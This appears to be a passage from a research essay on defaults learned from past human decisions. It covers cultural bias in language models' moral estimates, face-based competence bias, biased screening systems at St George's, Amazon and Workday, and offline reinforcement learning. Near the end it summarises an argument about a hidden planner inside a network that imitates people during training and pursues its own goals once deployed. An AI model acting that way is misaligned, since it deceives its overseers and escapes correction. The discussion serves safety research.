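Support for pushing the man averages 51% but differs widely between countries, so a default that always took the most likely action would push him if it copied the answers from some countries and not if it copied those from others. The trolley answers don't show how much of this is omission bias, because inaction always leads to more deaths and the study never reversed the default. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of the participants were young, college-educated men. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a check from outside this internet sample, found high acceptance among small-scale farmers in Nicaragua of sacrificing one person to save more.

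### Driving, yielding and personal distance

There is little direct evidence on physical defaults. The Moral Machine recorded what people thought a car should do in an emergency, not how they drive, when they give way or how close they stand to strangers. Its closest result is that people in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because people there see rules broken more often.

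Such a difference could matter if designers trained a car in one city and used it in another. If drivers in one city stop for 80% of people waiting at the kerb and drivers in another stop for 20%, a car trained in the first city and used in the second will stop where the drivers behind it don't expect it to, and they may run into it. A car trained in the second city and used in the first will drive on when pedestrians expect it to stop and may already be stepping into the road. Copying local habits faithfully would therefore be dangerous in both cases, even when the habit is yielding, which seems cautious but is only safe if people nearby expect it.

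Testing this would take some care, because unfamiliar streets alone could make a car perform badly abroad. Codevilla and colleagues' cars timed out more often in a new town even without traffic. To isolate the effect of custom, researchers could keep a simulated town fixed and change only how its pedestrians and other drivers behave.

### What models know about other countries' values

A designer without local records might ask a language model what people in a country would want. Surveys are one way to check its answer. In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models with American opinion polls, and the GlobalOpinionQA dataset extended such comparisons to many countries. *Which Humans?* reports that the more a society differed culturally from Western ones, the less a model's performance on psychological tasks resembled that of its people, with a correlation of −0.70.

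Later models match survey answers better, but they match Western answers most closely. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models against two large surveys, covering 55 and 39 countries. On the 55-country survey, the best models' moral judgements had a correlation of about 0.90 with people's answers. The average correlation across all the models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. Squaring these averages suggests that the models accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in Western answers but little more than a third elsewhere. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) also found closer matches for Western countries, and it found correlations near or below zero for many older and smaller models.

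A model's estimates can correlate highly with survey results and still lead to the wrong default. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that models tend to compress the differences between countries, which a correlation may not show. Suppose that 20%, 50% and 80% of doctors in three countries would change some order, and a model estimates 55%, 60% and 65%. The estimates correlate perfectly with the real figures, but a default that followed the estimated majority would change the order in all three countries, including the one where only 20% of doctors would.

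*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) examined the size and direction of such errors. Dolan (2026) describes the method in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. Zewail's team used survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity on a scale from 1 to 5. The team weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would respond, repeating every question ten times for a total of 103,680 estimates. They ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models.

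For each country, they measured the total error as a distance between the model's estimates $m_k$ and the survey averages $h_k$ for the six values:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}(m_k-h_k)^2}.$$

The distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The distance doesn't show the direction of the error, since a model that rated all six values half a point too low would score 1.22, and so would one that rated three half a point too low and three half a point too high. The researchers found that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The models tended to overrate care and authority in the West, and to underrate equality and purity almost everywhere. Dolan doesn't give the errors in rating points, so it is hard to judge from his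 account how many decisions they would change.

The models still underestimated the values of non-Western populations when prompted in local languages. To test this, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and asked the models the same questions, using languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu for both. The pattern also appeared under a different theory of morality, with data from 63 countries. Participants in the main survey answered online and may be better educated or more connected than their compatriots. Newer models may do better than the ones in this study.

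Some drug capsules contain gelatine from pigs, and some patients object to this on religious grounds. An agent that underrated how much patients care about purity might swap a tablet for a capsule without asking. The error would look like efficiency in the log, because the agent would have skipped a question it thought unnecessary.

*AI Psychometrics* found that several earlier models emphasized authority, loyalty and purity more in their own moral answers than politically moderate Americans did. A designer who asks a model what people in Morocco would do, rather than what to do, may get answers biased in a different direction, so an audit of one kind of question doesn't cover the other.

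### Judging people by their faces

A model's defaults can inherit wrong ideas about individuals as well as about countries. People readily judge strangers' competence and honesty by their faces, although research finds little or no truth in these judgements. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) tested whether four language models do the same, in 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials.

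Lehr and colleagues showed the models two versions of the same computer-generated face and asked which person was more competent. In another test, they asked whom to hire as president of a large university, whose start-up to invest in and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The faces came from earlier studies of people, in which researchers had identified the features that people associate with competence and altered each face to have more or fewer of them. The table gives the share of trials in which each model picked the face that people would typically rate as more competent, which would be 50% by chance.

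| Model | More competent | Hiring and money decisions | Hiring and money decisions, similar faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

The three newer models reason before they answer, but they relied on faces more than GPT-4o did in the decisions about hiring and money. GPT-5 relied on faces almost every time, even when the two faces differed only slightly.

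For the competence question, Lehr and colleagues estimated that people would pick the expected face 62.7% of the time, against GPT-4o's 87.8%. They had no choices by people to compare, so they derived the figure from people's ratings of single faces, with a method based on Thurstone's law of comparative judgement. In its usual form, for independent ratings with averages $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the law gives

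$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula suggests one way for a copy to look more biased than people without exaggerating their average opinion. If two faces are one rating point apart on average and ratings of each have a standard deviation of 2.2, people pick the favoured face 63% of the time. Keep the gap at one point but cut the standard deviation to 0.6, and the figure rises to 88%. Removing people's noise while keeping their shared bias could produce the whole difference.

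Similarly, the strength of the competence-related features explained 81% of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings but less than 4% in people's. Lehr and colleagues suggest greater uniformity as one possible source of the gap, and they warn that neither comparison exactly repeats a study of people. They don't estimate how often people would base the hiring and money decisions on faces, so the table can't show that the models are more biased than human recruiters.

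The test was also artificial in ways that made the bias more likely to appear. The models saw only a face, and the prompts told them to follow their instincts if unsure. A recruiter would normally have a CV too, but a default still applies when such evidence doesn't settle the decision. Suppose the hospital agent has a photograph of each patient on file and can't decide whether to renew a prescription for an addictive painkiller. If its default draws on a language model with this bias, patients who look untrustworthy could lose their pain relief.

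Training has reduced some better-known biases. Lehr and colleagues cite work showing that GPT-4o associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't favour male candidates when giving hiring advice. Faces could bring back a preference for men, because people also see competent-looking faces as more masculine. An auditor could miss this by checking only whether changing a patient's recorded sex changes an agent's decisions.

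### Remedies and their costs

Recruiting demonstrators more widely is valuable because it reveals that customs differ, but a single default can't follow conflicting customs. In the sleeping-pill example, a default that always takes the most likely action stays the same until southern hospitals supply half of the orders. Beyond that point it stops the pills everywhere, so northern patients get the southern custom.

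Using separate defaults for each place solves that problem, but each default is then based on fewer records. If a small hospital has 20 relevant orders and its doctors follow a custom 60% of the time, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than half of the orders reflect it, and the default would then adopt the opposite. Patients and doctors also move, and not everyone in a region shares its customs. Asking a language model to fill gaps in the records is unreliable. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* cites evidence that telling a model to answer as someone from a given country did not help for 19 to 29% of countries.

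Local defaults can also bring in local injustice. In the Moral Machine data, people from countries with more economic inequality distinguished more sharply between rich and poor characters. A default that followed such a country's choices would protect poor people less where they are already worse off. Separate defaults for groups of patients are riskier still, because they would build in the unequal treatment seen in the painkiller example.

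Designers can sometimes remove the information that the bias depends on. Lehr and colleagues suggest keeping facial images out of high-stakes decisions. That rule is sensible for hiring but harder to apply in a hospital, where yellowing in the face may be the first sign that a drug is damaging the liver. They also point out that developers can't list every subtle bias in advance and fix them one by one.

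The remaining option is to choose openly whose judgement counts and write the choice down. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving did this in 2017, when it ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. The rule conflicts with the preference for saving the young, one of the strongest in the Moral Machine data. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow the public, but they expect a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child under such a rule. People who reject the rules may also refuse to use the cars. An open choice makes the bias easier to challenge but may not reduce it, because a panel of experts has customs of its own.

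A designer could combine these approaches by letting defaults follow local custom on matters of convention and setting one rule for choices that determine who gets better treatment. Defaults for sleeping pills would probably follow local custom, and those for pain relief would probably follow the single rule. Giving way to people who cross the road illegally is harder to classify, because it is a local driving habit that also determines which pedestrians a car protects.

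## Records of working systems built on past human decisions

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, simulators and surveys. Institutions have also used systems built on past human decisions to sort real people, and officials, researchers and journalists later worked out what some of those systems did. These systems scored everyone, and none was a cautious agent with a fallback. Their records therefore show what happens when a copy of human decision-making decides alone, as a learned default does whenever an agent's models disagree.

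### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three quarters of its applicants after reading only their application forms. Around 70% of those it interviewed received an offer, so most of the selection happened at the first screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors who read the forms, studied how he and his colleagues made their choices and wrote a program to mimic them. He hoped to save time and remove the assessors' inconsistencies. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists they copied by removing the same kind of inconsistency.

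Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that Franglen kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all of the initial selection.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three points on average. Those numbers are hard to interpret without the full scale of the scores, but Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so 60 interviews were roughly 12% of the total. At the usual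 rate, those interviews would have led to about 42 offers a year.

A fixed deduction changes the result only for people near the cut-off. An outstanding applicant could lose 15 points and still get an interview, while a weak applicant would not have got one anyway. A hospital that tested its default only on clear-cut prescriptions could likewise find no unequal treatment.

Some staff became worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants and reviewed the program. They noticed that it used names and places of birth. Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986, two senior lecturers, A. Burke and J. Collier, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act.

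The Commission for Racial Equality reported on the case in *Medical school admissions* (1988). It found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, and a minister confirmed in the British Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard). The commission strongly criticised the staff. Many did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. The commission decided not to serve the school with a formal notice. The school dropped the program and offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

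The bias in St George's screening was hard to see in the make-up of its student body. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. According to *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), many non-Caucasian students with good exam results still got in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places. At St George's, 37% of non-Caucasians entered this way, compared with 11% of Caucasians.

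Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, so anyone assessing its harms has to look at the organisation around it. The clearing figures illustrate this. Similarly, a hospital's default could leave one group of patients in pain until emergency staff treated them. Total painkiller use might then look equal across groups, even though that group had waited much longer for relief.

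### Agreement with people as a test

The school's administrators took the program's agreement with the panel as proof that it could replace human selectors. This was an understandable mistake, because nobody had a list of the applicants who truly deserved an interview, and the panel's choices were the closest substitute. The school also trusted the panel, so a program that made the same choices seemed trustworthy too. But when a test uses demonstrators' choices as the right answers, a program also scores well for copying their prejudices. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system.

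The test even scores the biased program higher than a fairer one. IEEE Spectrum reads the 90–95% as the share of applications on which the program and the panel agreed. Suppose one program matches the panel on all 2,000 applications, and another differs only where race or sex tipped the decision. The fairer program selects 60 people for interview whom the panel rejected and, to keep the number of interviews the same, rejects 60 whom the panel accepted. Its decisions now differ from the panel's on 120 applications, so its agreement is only 94%. Anyone who adjusts a program to raise agreement, as Franglen did, will therefore make it less fair.

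Agreement of 94% is within the range that satisfied the school. The administrators could not have known from that figure alone whether the program was fair and differed from the panel in a few cases, or was biased and made a few random errors.

The school needed to compare applicants with similar grades and see whether their chances of an interview differed by sex or ethnic group. Calculating agreement with the panel separately for each group would not have solved the problem, because the panel's treatment of each group was part of the standard. Similarly, a learned default's high agreement with the doctors it copies shows that the copying worked. To find out whether the copied action is right, the designer needs a standard that does not depend on those doctors' habits.

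### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, Amazon began building programs to review job applicants' CVs. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on the accounts of five people familiar with it. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. By 2015, the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

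Amazon's hiring tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges, according to a passage of Dastin's report quoted by the blog Superpunch (2018). It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon edited the programs to treat the particular terms it had found as neutral, but they could still have sorted candidates unfairly in other ways.

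Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) reports that the tool's models learned from patterns in CVs submitted over ten years, most of them from men. This leaves open whether the models were trained to predict recruiters' decisions, so it does not establish that the tool copied sexist recruiters, although commentators often present it that way.

Recruiters who treat everyone equally can still leave records that produce a biased tool. Suppose a company received 900 CVs from men and 100 from women and hired 20% of each group. Of the women, 50 had the word "women's" on their CVs, and the company hired 10 of them, also 20%. Penalising the word would not help a model predict who gets hired. But a model that scores CVs by how closely they resemble those of past hires will penalise it, because it appears on only 10 of the 200 successful CVs.

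A hospital agent could make the same error if its designer defined the default as "whatever is most typical of past patients". A treatment for a rare kind of patient is untypical of patients overall, even if doctors always gave it to patients of that kind. Behavioural cloning avoids this problem because it predicts the action given the patient, as long as the records include enough of those rare patients.

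The reporting also leaves some doubt about why Amazon abandoned the tool. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* attributes the decision, which it dates to early 2017, to the company's inability to ensure that the tool would not find new ways to discriminate. According to the version of the Reuters story in Arab News (2018), the technology was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down. Both problems may have contributed, and they may be connected, since Glickman and Sharot's network turned a slight bias into a fixed rule when its training labels were close to random. Nobody has reported testing whether this happened at Amazon.

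Editing the tool was a form of masking and had the same weakness as masking in the driving experiments. If a hospital removed every patient's sex from its records, its default could still respond to the wording of the notes. An auditor who finds one offending word should expect others.

### Cost as a measure of need

Some designers predict an outcome instead of copying decisions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that this can still lead to unequal treatment. They studied commercial software that American health systems use to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The software scored patients by their predicted health-care costs. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

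The software was not imitating anyone's choice of whom to help. But a patient's costs depend on the care the patient gets as well as on how ill the patient is:

$$\text{cost} = \text{need} \times \text{spending per unit of need}.$$

The health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same need, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for White patients and $1,500 for Black patients, and the software offers extra help to anyone whose expected costs reach $12,000. Even if the software predicts costs perfectly, a White patient will qualify with six illnesses, while a Black patient will unfairly need eight.

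In the real data, correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to slides on the study from SCAN Health Plan, an American health insurer, the software covered 70 million patients a year and predicted their costs accurately. A buyer who checked only the cost predictions would have been satisfied, much as the school was when the program agreed with its panel.

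For a cautious agent, this kind of error is worse than a mistake in one of its models. If the designer uses cost savings or fewer hospital visits as a stand-in for the patient's health, the error is in the utility itself, so every model's predictions are evaluated with the same wrong measure. Three models might differ widely on how a drug works and still all predict that withholding it will save money, so the unanimity rule would offer no protection.

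This complicates the earlier advice to correct shared bias with evidence about outcomes. Outcomes help when they measure what the patient needs and do not depend on how willingly people treated the patient in the past. Blood tests taken on a fixed schedule come close to meeting both conditions. Counting only the complaints that doctors chose to follow up makes a group that doctors take less seriously appear healthier than it is.

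### A lawsuit over screening software

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to process job applications. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, claims that he was turned down for around 100 jobs through Workday's platform because its screening tools discriminate. So far the court in *Mobley v. Workday* has mainly decided which claims can go ahead.

According to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as an employer in the case. She dismissed the claim that any discrimination was intentional. The court later authorised a notice inviting people to join the age-discrimination claim if they had applied through the platform since 24 September 2020 and were at least 40 when they applied. Winston Cooks LLC's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring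 Software* (2026), a release from one of the plaintiffs' law firms, gives 7 March 2026 as the deadline.

On 22 June 2026, Lin largely denied Workday's motion to dismiss the latest version of the complaint. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California's employment law and the federal Americans with Disabilities Act can proceed, while a claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds. Lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* note that this was not a final ruling on the merits. The court has not found that Workday's software discriminates or that it learned from employers' past decisions. The case is therefore weak evidence about inherited bias, though it may produce more evidence later.

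Workday says the claims are false and that its technology looks only at job qualifications. The plaintiffs allege the software uses "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which illness can cause. If recruiters had a habit of passing over people with gaps, a system trained on their decisions could learn that habit without any data on whether applicants were disabled. Lin allowed this claim to proceed, but nobody has yet proved it.

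The plaintiffs allege that Workday's software ranked applicants and rejected some automatically, whereas Workday says that its tools make no hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. Even if customers can overrule a ranking, a low one works as a default rejection when a recruiter with 500 applications opens only the top 50. A hospital that describes its agent's default as "only a recommendation" should therefore measure how often doctors change it.

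### What the cases leave unknown

Case records can show that a harm happened, and the better ones also show why competent people missed it, but they can't show how common such harms are. A biased system that nobody suspects leaves no public record, and neither does a fair one that works as intended. Ten publicly known biased systems could be half of 20 such systems or 1% of 1,000.

Discrimination is also more likely to become public, because it is illegal and a rejected applicant can compare her treatment with that of others. A patient who is kept on an ineffective prescription has no obvious comparison, and the result may look like the normal course of the illness. The lack of famous cases of systems copying a human preference for inaction is therefore not evidence that the problem is rare. Experiments and deliberate testing are needed to find out how common it is.

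The cases also don't show whether people would have done better. The program at St George's was biased because the assessors were, and people took over the screening again after the school scrapped it. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74), after allowing for qualifications and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. McManus analyzed 92,676 applications from 1996 and 1997 and still found ethnic-minority applicants at a disadvantage.

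McManus also found that male applicants were now at a disadvantage, whereas the St George's program had penalised women. This reversal suggests a risk in automating the habits of one period. If the direction of a bias changes over 15 years, a default learned at the start will be both unfair and different from current practice by the end. The two results come from different sets of schools, though, so they don't prove that the same assessors changed their minds.

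Westminster had a smaller share of students with non-European names than St George's. Lowry and Macpherson also caution that this alone does not show that Westminster's selectors were more biased, because nobody knew how many people with such names had applied there. The health-care study's figures of 17.7% and 46.5% compare the software with a corrected version of itself, so neither shows whom doctors would have chosen without any software.

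To compare an agent with current practice before introducing a default, a hospital could give the same sample of past orders to the agent and to doctors working as usual, then have specialists judge both sets of decisions without knowing which came from the agent. The agent might be biased and still improve on the ward's present practice. That would be a reason to use it with a correction, but not to stop looking for the bias.

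### Making an old bias measurable

A program that copies a biased panel can make the bias easier to prove. IEEE Spectrum describes racial and sexual discrimination as rampant in British universities at the time, and suggests that St George's was caught only because it had put its biases into a program. The program's rules gave the commission concrete evidence that would have been much harder to get from the assessors, who could have given an academic reason for almost any rejection.

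A program also makes a direct experiment possible. An investigator can enter the same application twice, change only the name, and record the difference in score:

$$\Delta = s(x, \text{European name}) - s(x, \text{non-European name}).$$

Scoring the same application under two names would have shown a 15-point difference for some applicants at St George's. This test is difficult to run on human assessors, who may recognise the repeated form or guess the test's purpose. It also works on a neural network, although no single line of the network's code contains the deduction. The designer of a hospital's default could run every archived order under two patient names overnight without affecting anyone's treatment.

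The test detects only bias triggered by the cue that the investigator thought to change. Amazon's edited tool would presumably have passed a test that added or removed the word "women's", even if it still preferred CVs with typically male verbs. To catch the remaining bias, an auditor has to compare the results of whole groups, which requires knowing who belongs to each group. The commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the university application form. Lowry and Macpherson thought this ironic, since it meant identifying people in order to protect them. A hospital may similarly need to keep data on sex and ethnicity for its auditors, even if it withholds the data from the agent.

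Someone must also act on the test results. At St George's, the man who reassured the internal review had written the program. The commission advised that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage of selection. For a learned default, this would mean that someone other than the designer runs the tests, sees the results and has the power to switch the default off.

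## Arguments about when inherited caution is harmless

A hospital that has measured how strongly its learned default favors leaving orders unchanged still has to decide whether to remove that bias. Some of the bias protects patients. The case for keeping it is strongest when a mistake would be permanent and waiting would do little harm, and the case weakens as more people depend on the same default.

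### Why familiar actions deserve some trust

If doctors have taken an action thousands of times without a disaster, disasters are probably rare, but there is no such evidence for an action nobody has tried. For example, if the true disaster rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no disasters in 3,000 similar cases would be only about 5%, since $(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$.

The argument works only if someone would have noticed the disaster and linked it to the action. Doctors could prescribe a drug 3,000 times without noticing that it slightly shortens patients' lives. The past cases must also resemble the present one, and an agent mostly needs its default in unusual cases. If only 30 of the 3,000 patients were similar, the same calculation can rule out only disaster rates above about 1 in 10.

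Waiting has a separate advantage when the agent expects to learn something. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Suppose a new drug would help a patient with probability $p$, for a gain of $G$, and would otherwise damage the patient's hearing permanently, for a loss of $L$. A test next week will show which, and a week's delay costs $c$. Then

$$\text{act now: } pG-(1-p)L, \qquad \text{wait: } pG-c,$$

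so waiting is better whenever $c < (1-p)L$. With $p=0.6$, $G=4$, $L=5$ and $c=0.5$, acting now is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 1.9. The difference of 1.5 is the option value, after subtracting the cost of the delay.

Small changes to the example make acting better than waiting. If the patient is deteriorating and a week's delay reduces the payoff by 3, waiting is worth −0.6 and the agent should act. If the side effect would wear off, so that $L$ is only 0.5, the agent should also act, because it can try the drug and stop. If nobody has ordered the test, the patient loses a week by waiting without the agent getting any new information.

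A doctor who leaves an order unchanged until a blood test comes back plans to review it then, but the log records only the unchanged order. A default cloned from that log copies the waiting without the planned review, so it may not preserve the option to change the order when the result arrives.

### Biases that suit their setting

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi question whether cognitive biases should be removed from language models. They distinguish these biases from social stereotypes, which most researchers agree should be removed. They argue that a cognitive bias may be either an error or an adaptation to a particular context. For example, people prefer a treatment described as having 90% survival to one described as having 10% mortality, although the two are equivalent. But a physician may deliberately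 choose the positive wording, given the alternatives available, to give the patient some hope while deciding.

One could therefore keep the biases that work well and remove the rest, but, as they point out, a bias can work well in one place and badly in another, and someone has to decide what counts as working well. Leaving orders alone might suit a ward where specialists review every drug each morning, but be dangerous in a nursing home where a doctor visits once a month. A default trained in one and used in the other would keep the same bias but produce different results.

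Their piece is a comment and reports no experiment, so it gives no reason to think that any particular bias is useful. It also gives little support to someone who wants to keep a preference for inaction because it seems neutral. Their example is a self-driving car that stays on course and hits three pedestrians when it could have turned and hit one, and they write that staying on course is not a neutral stance.

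The line between cognitive and social biases is also less clear for a default action than for a written sentence. Suppose doctors are equally reluctant to change any patient's prescription, but the old drug works less well in one ethnic group. Their omission bias would then do most of its harm to that group.

### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

Some experiments with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of past decisions, suggest that staying close to those decisions can be surprisingly safe. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents in simulated tasks. They gave many of the agents deliberately wrong rewards, which were either all zero, random numbers, or the true rewards with the sign reversed.

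In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward as fast as possible without falling. The table shows results for one algorithm, ATAC, on records from a single moderately good program and on mixed records from several programs. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps.

| | Single source: score | Single source: steps | Mixed sources: score | Mixed sources: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 44.3 | 457 | 15.0 | 197 |
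| Behavioural cloning | 53.3 | 541 | 26.7 | 345 |
| ATAC, true rewards | 84.8 | 808 | 101.5 | 1,000 |
| ATAC, zero rewards | 94.0 | 1,000 | 65.7 | 905 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 92.3 | 999 | 77.2 | 909 |
| ATAC, reversed rewards | 91.5 | 998 | 48.1 | 910 |

When the records came from a single source, the agent did better after training on reversed rewards than on the true ones, even though the reversed rewards penalised hopping forward and staying upright.

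The explanation has two parts. The algorithm is pessimistic, so it assigns a low value to anything that leads outside its records. In effect it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded situations and actions},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward it received, right or wrong. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency a survival instinct. The second part is a bias in the data. Runs ended when the robot fell, so the long runs were the good ones, and the only way to stay on familiar ground for long was to keep hopping. If every policy that satisfies the constraint is a good one, the reward hardly matters.

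Behavioural cloning doesn't look ahead in this way. In a small grid containing a key and some lava, the researchers cut off every recorded run that touched lava. A clone trained on these runs failed to reach the key, but a pessimistic learner reached it with any of the three wrong rewards.

This protection was weaker with the mixed records. They contain many ways of staying upright, some of them slow, so the agent needed the true reward to choose among them. The protection was mostly absent for a simulated running robot whose recorded runs all lasted 1,000 steps, however badly it ran. The protection also depended on the algorithm. CQL, a popular alternative to ATAC, scored 81.4 with true rewards and 2.0 with zero rewards on records from a two-legged walker.

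Li and colleagues suggest measuring how much the data help by comparing the best achievable score $J^*$ with the worst score from the three wrong rewards:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{reversed}}),\,0\}}.$$

If the best score is 100, this gives about 12 for the single-source records above and about 2 for the mixed ones. A designer who wants a default that stays safe even when the reward is badly chosen would prefer the single-source records, which conflicts with the earlier advice to recruit demonstrators widely.

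The experiment's results are hard to apply to a hospital for several reasons. The demonstrators were programs, not people. The researchers chose each algorithm's settings by its true score in the simulator, so even the agents trained on wrong rewards benefited somewhat from the true one. They also deleted the moments when the robots fell, because otherwise an agent could have fallen and still stayed within the recorded behavior. A designer using hospital logs would have to remove deaths as well as slower harms, which are much harder to identify.

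Deleting bad steps can work reasonably well when they are easy to identify. On 16 other tasks, the researchers removed every step that incurred a safety penalty and then trained ATAC without any safety information. It stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised method on each task.

The caution that keeps the robot upright can also preserve unfair treatment. Li and colleagues warn that offline reinforcement learning can absorb racial and gender biases from its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily correct them. If no patient in some group ever received a full dose of painkiller in the data, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would not prescribe one to that group, however large the reward for relieving pain.

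Later researchers have mostly treated the effect as something to control for. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards to check datasets. If an agent does well with them, the dataset can't be used to test whether a method has learned the right reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trained simulated cars to brake for pedestrians. Simple reward labels were enough in easy scenes, but the cars needed more informative labels when something hid the pedestrian. This result is discouraging for default actions because they have to work in the hard cases.

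### Imitation and extinction

Human-like behaviour may be good protection against one harm, human extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced program trained to imitate people would very probably not cause it. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they did. A program that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, while its training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from one.

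They answer six objections. The one they find hardest adapts an argument from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which was about other kinds of training. A network might develop a part that plans towards goals of its own. This part would imitate people well during training so that training left it unchanged, then pursue its goals once the network was in use.

Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner would never have seen its choices affect anything outside the computation, so it has little reason to expect that they later will. They add that its only useful job during training is to approve the output of the part that imitates. A fixed "yes" would do that job equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this second argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It needs more care if the planner and the imitator share parameters.

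The conclusion is also limited to pure imitators, which Cohen and Hutter contrast with long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible. Cohen and colleagues describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners with a penalty that keeps them close to a predictive model. The argument therefore covers a default cloned from doctors and used only as a fallback, but not an agent that optimises against that default.

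The argument does not cover lesser harms. It works because causing extinction is so unlike anything people do, but people keep patients on the wrong dose every day. The formal guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved has the same limit.

### The people inaction harms

Inaction also harms people, but the harm is harder to see because it has no date or signed order attached to it, as the harm from an action usually does. In the vaccination example, no single parent would have seen a pattern in the 400 extra deaths among a million children.

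The current arrangement may also be unfair, and a default makes it harder to change. Suppose doctors give 20 mg of a painkiller to patients in one group and 10 mg to equally ill patients in another. If an agent learns those doses as its default and follows the unanimity rule, it will keep the second group on half the dose if even one of its models does not rate a higher dose as better. Nobody applied such a strict test when the unequal doses first came about. The rule requires justification only for departures from past practice, so it preserves the advantage of whichever group that practice favoured.

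Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to find out whether a preference for the current state is justified. Their opening case was a safe and affordable technology for raising intelligence, but as the EA Forum notes, the test applies to any decision about moving away from the status quo along a continuous scale. For a dose, it goes like this:

1. Someone rejects a proposal to lower the dose, on the grounds that the overall consequences would be bad.
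2. Ask the same person about raising it.
3. If they favour raising it, they have a view about the right direction, and the test finds no fault with them.
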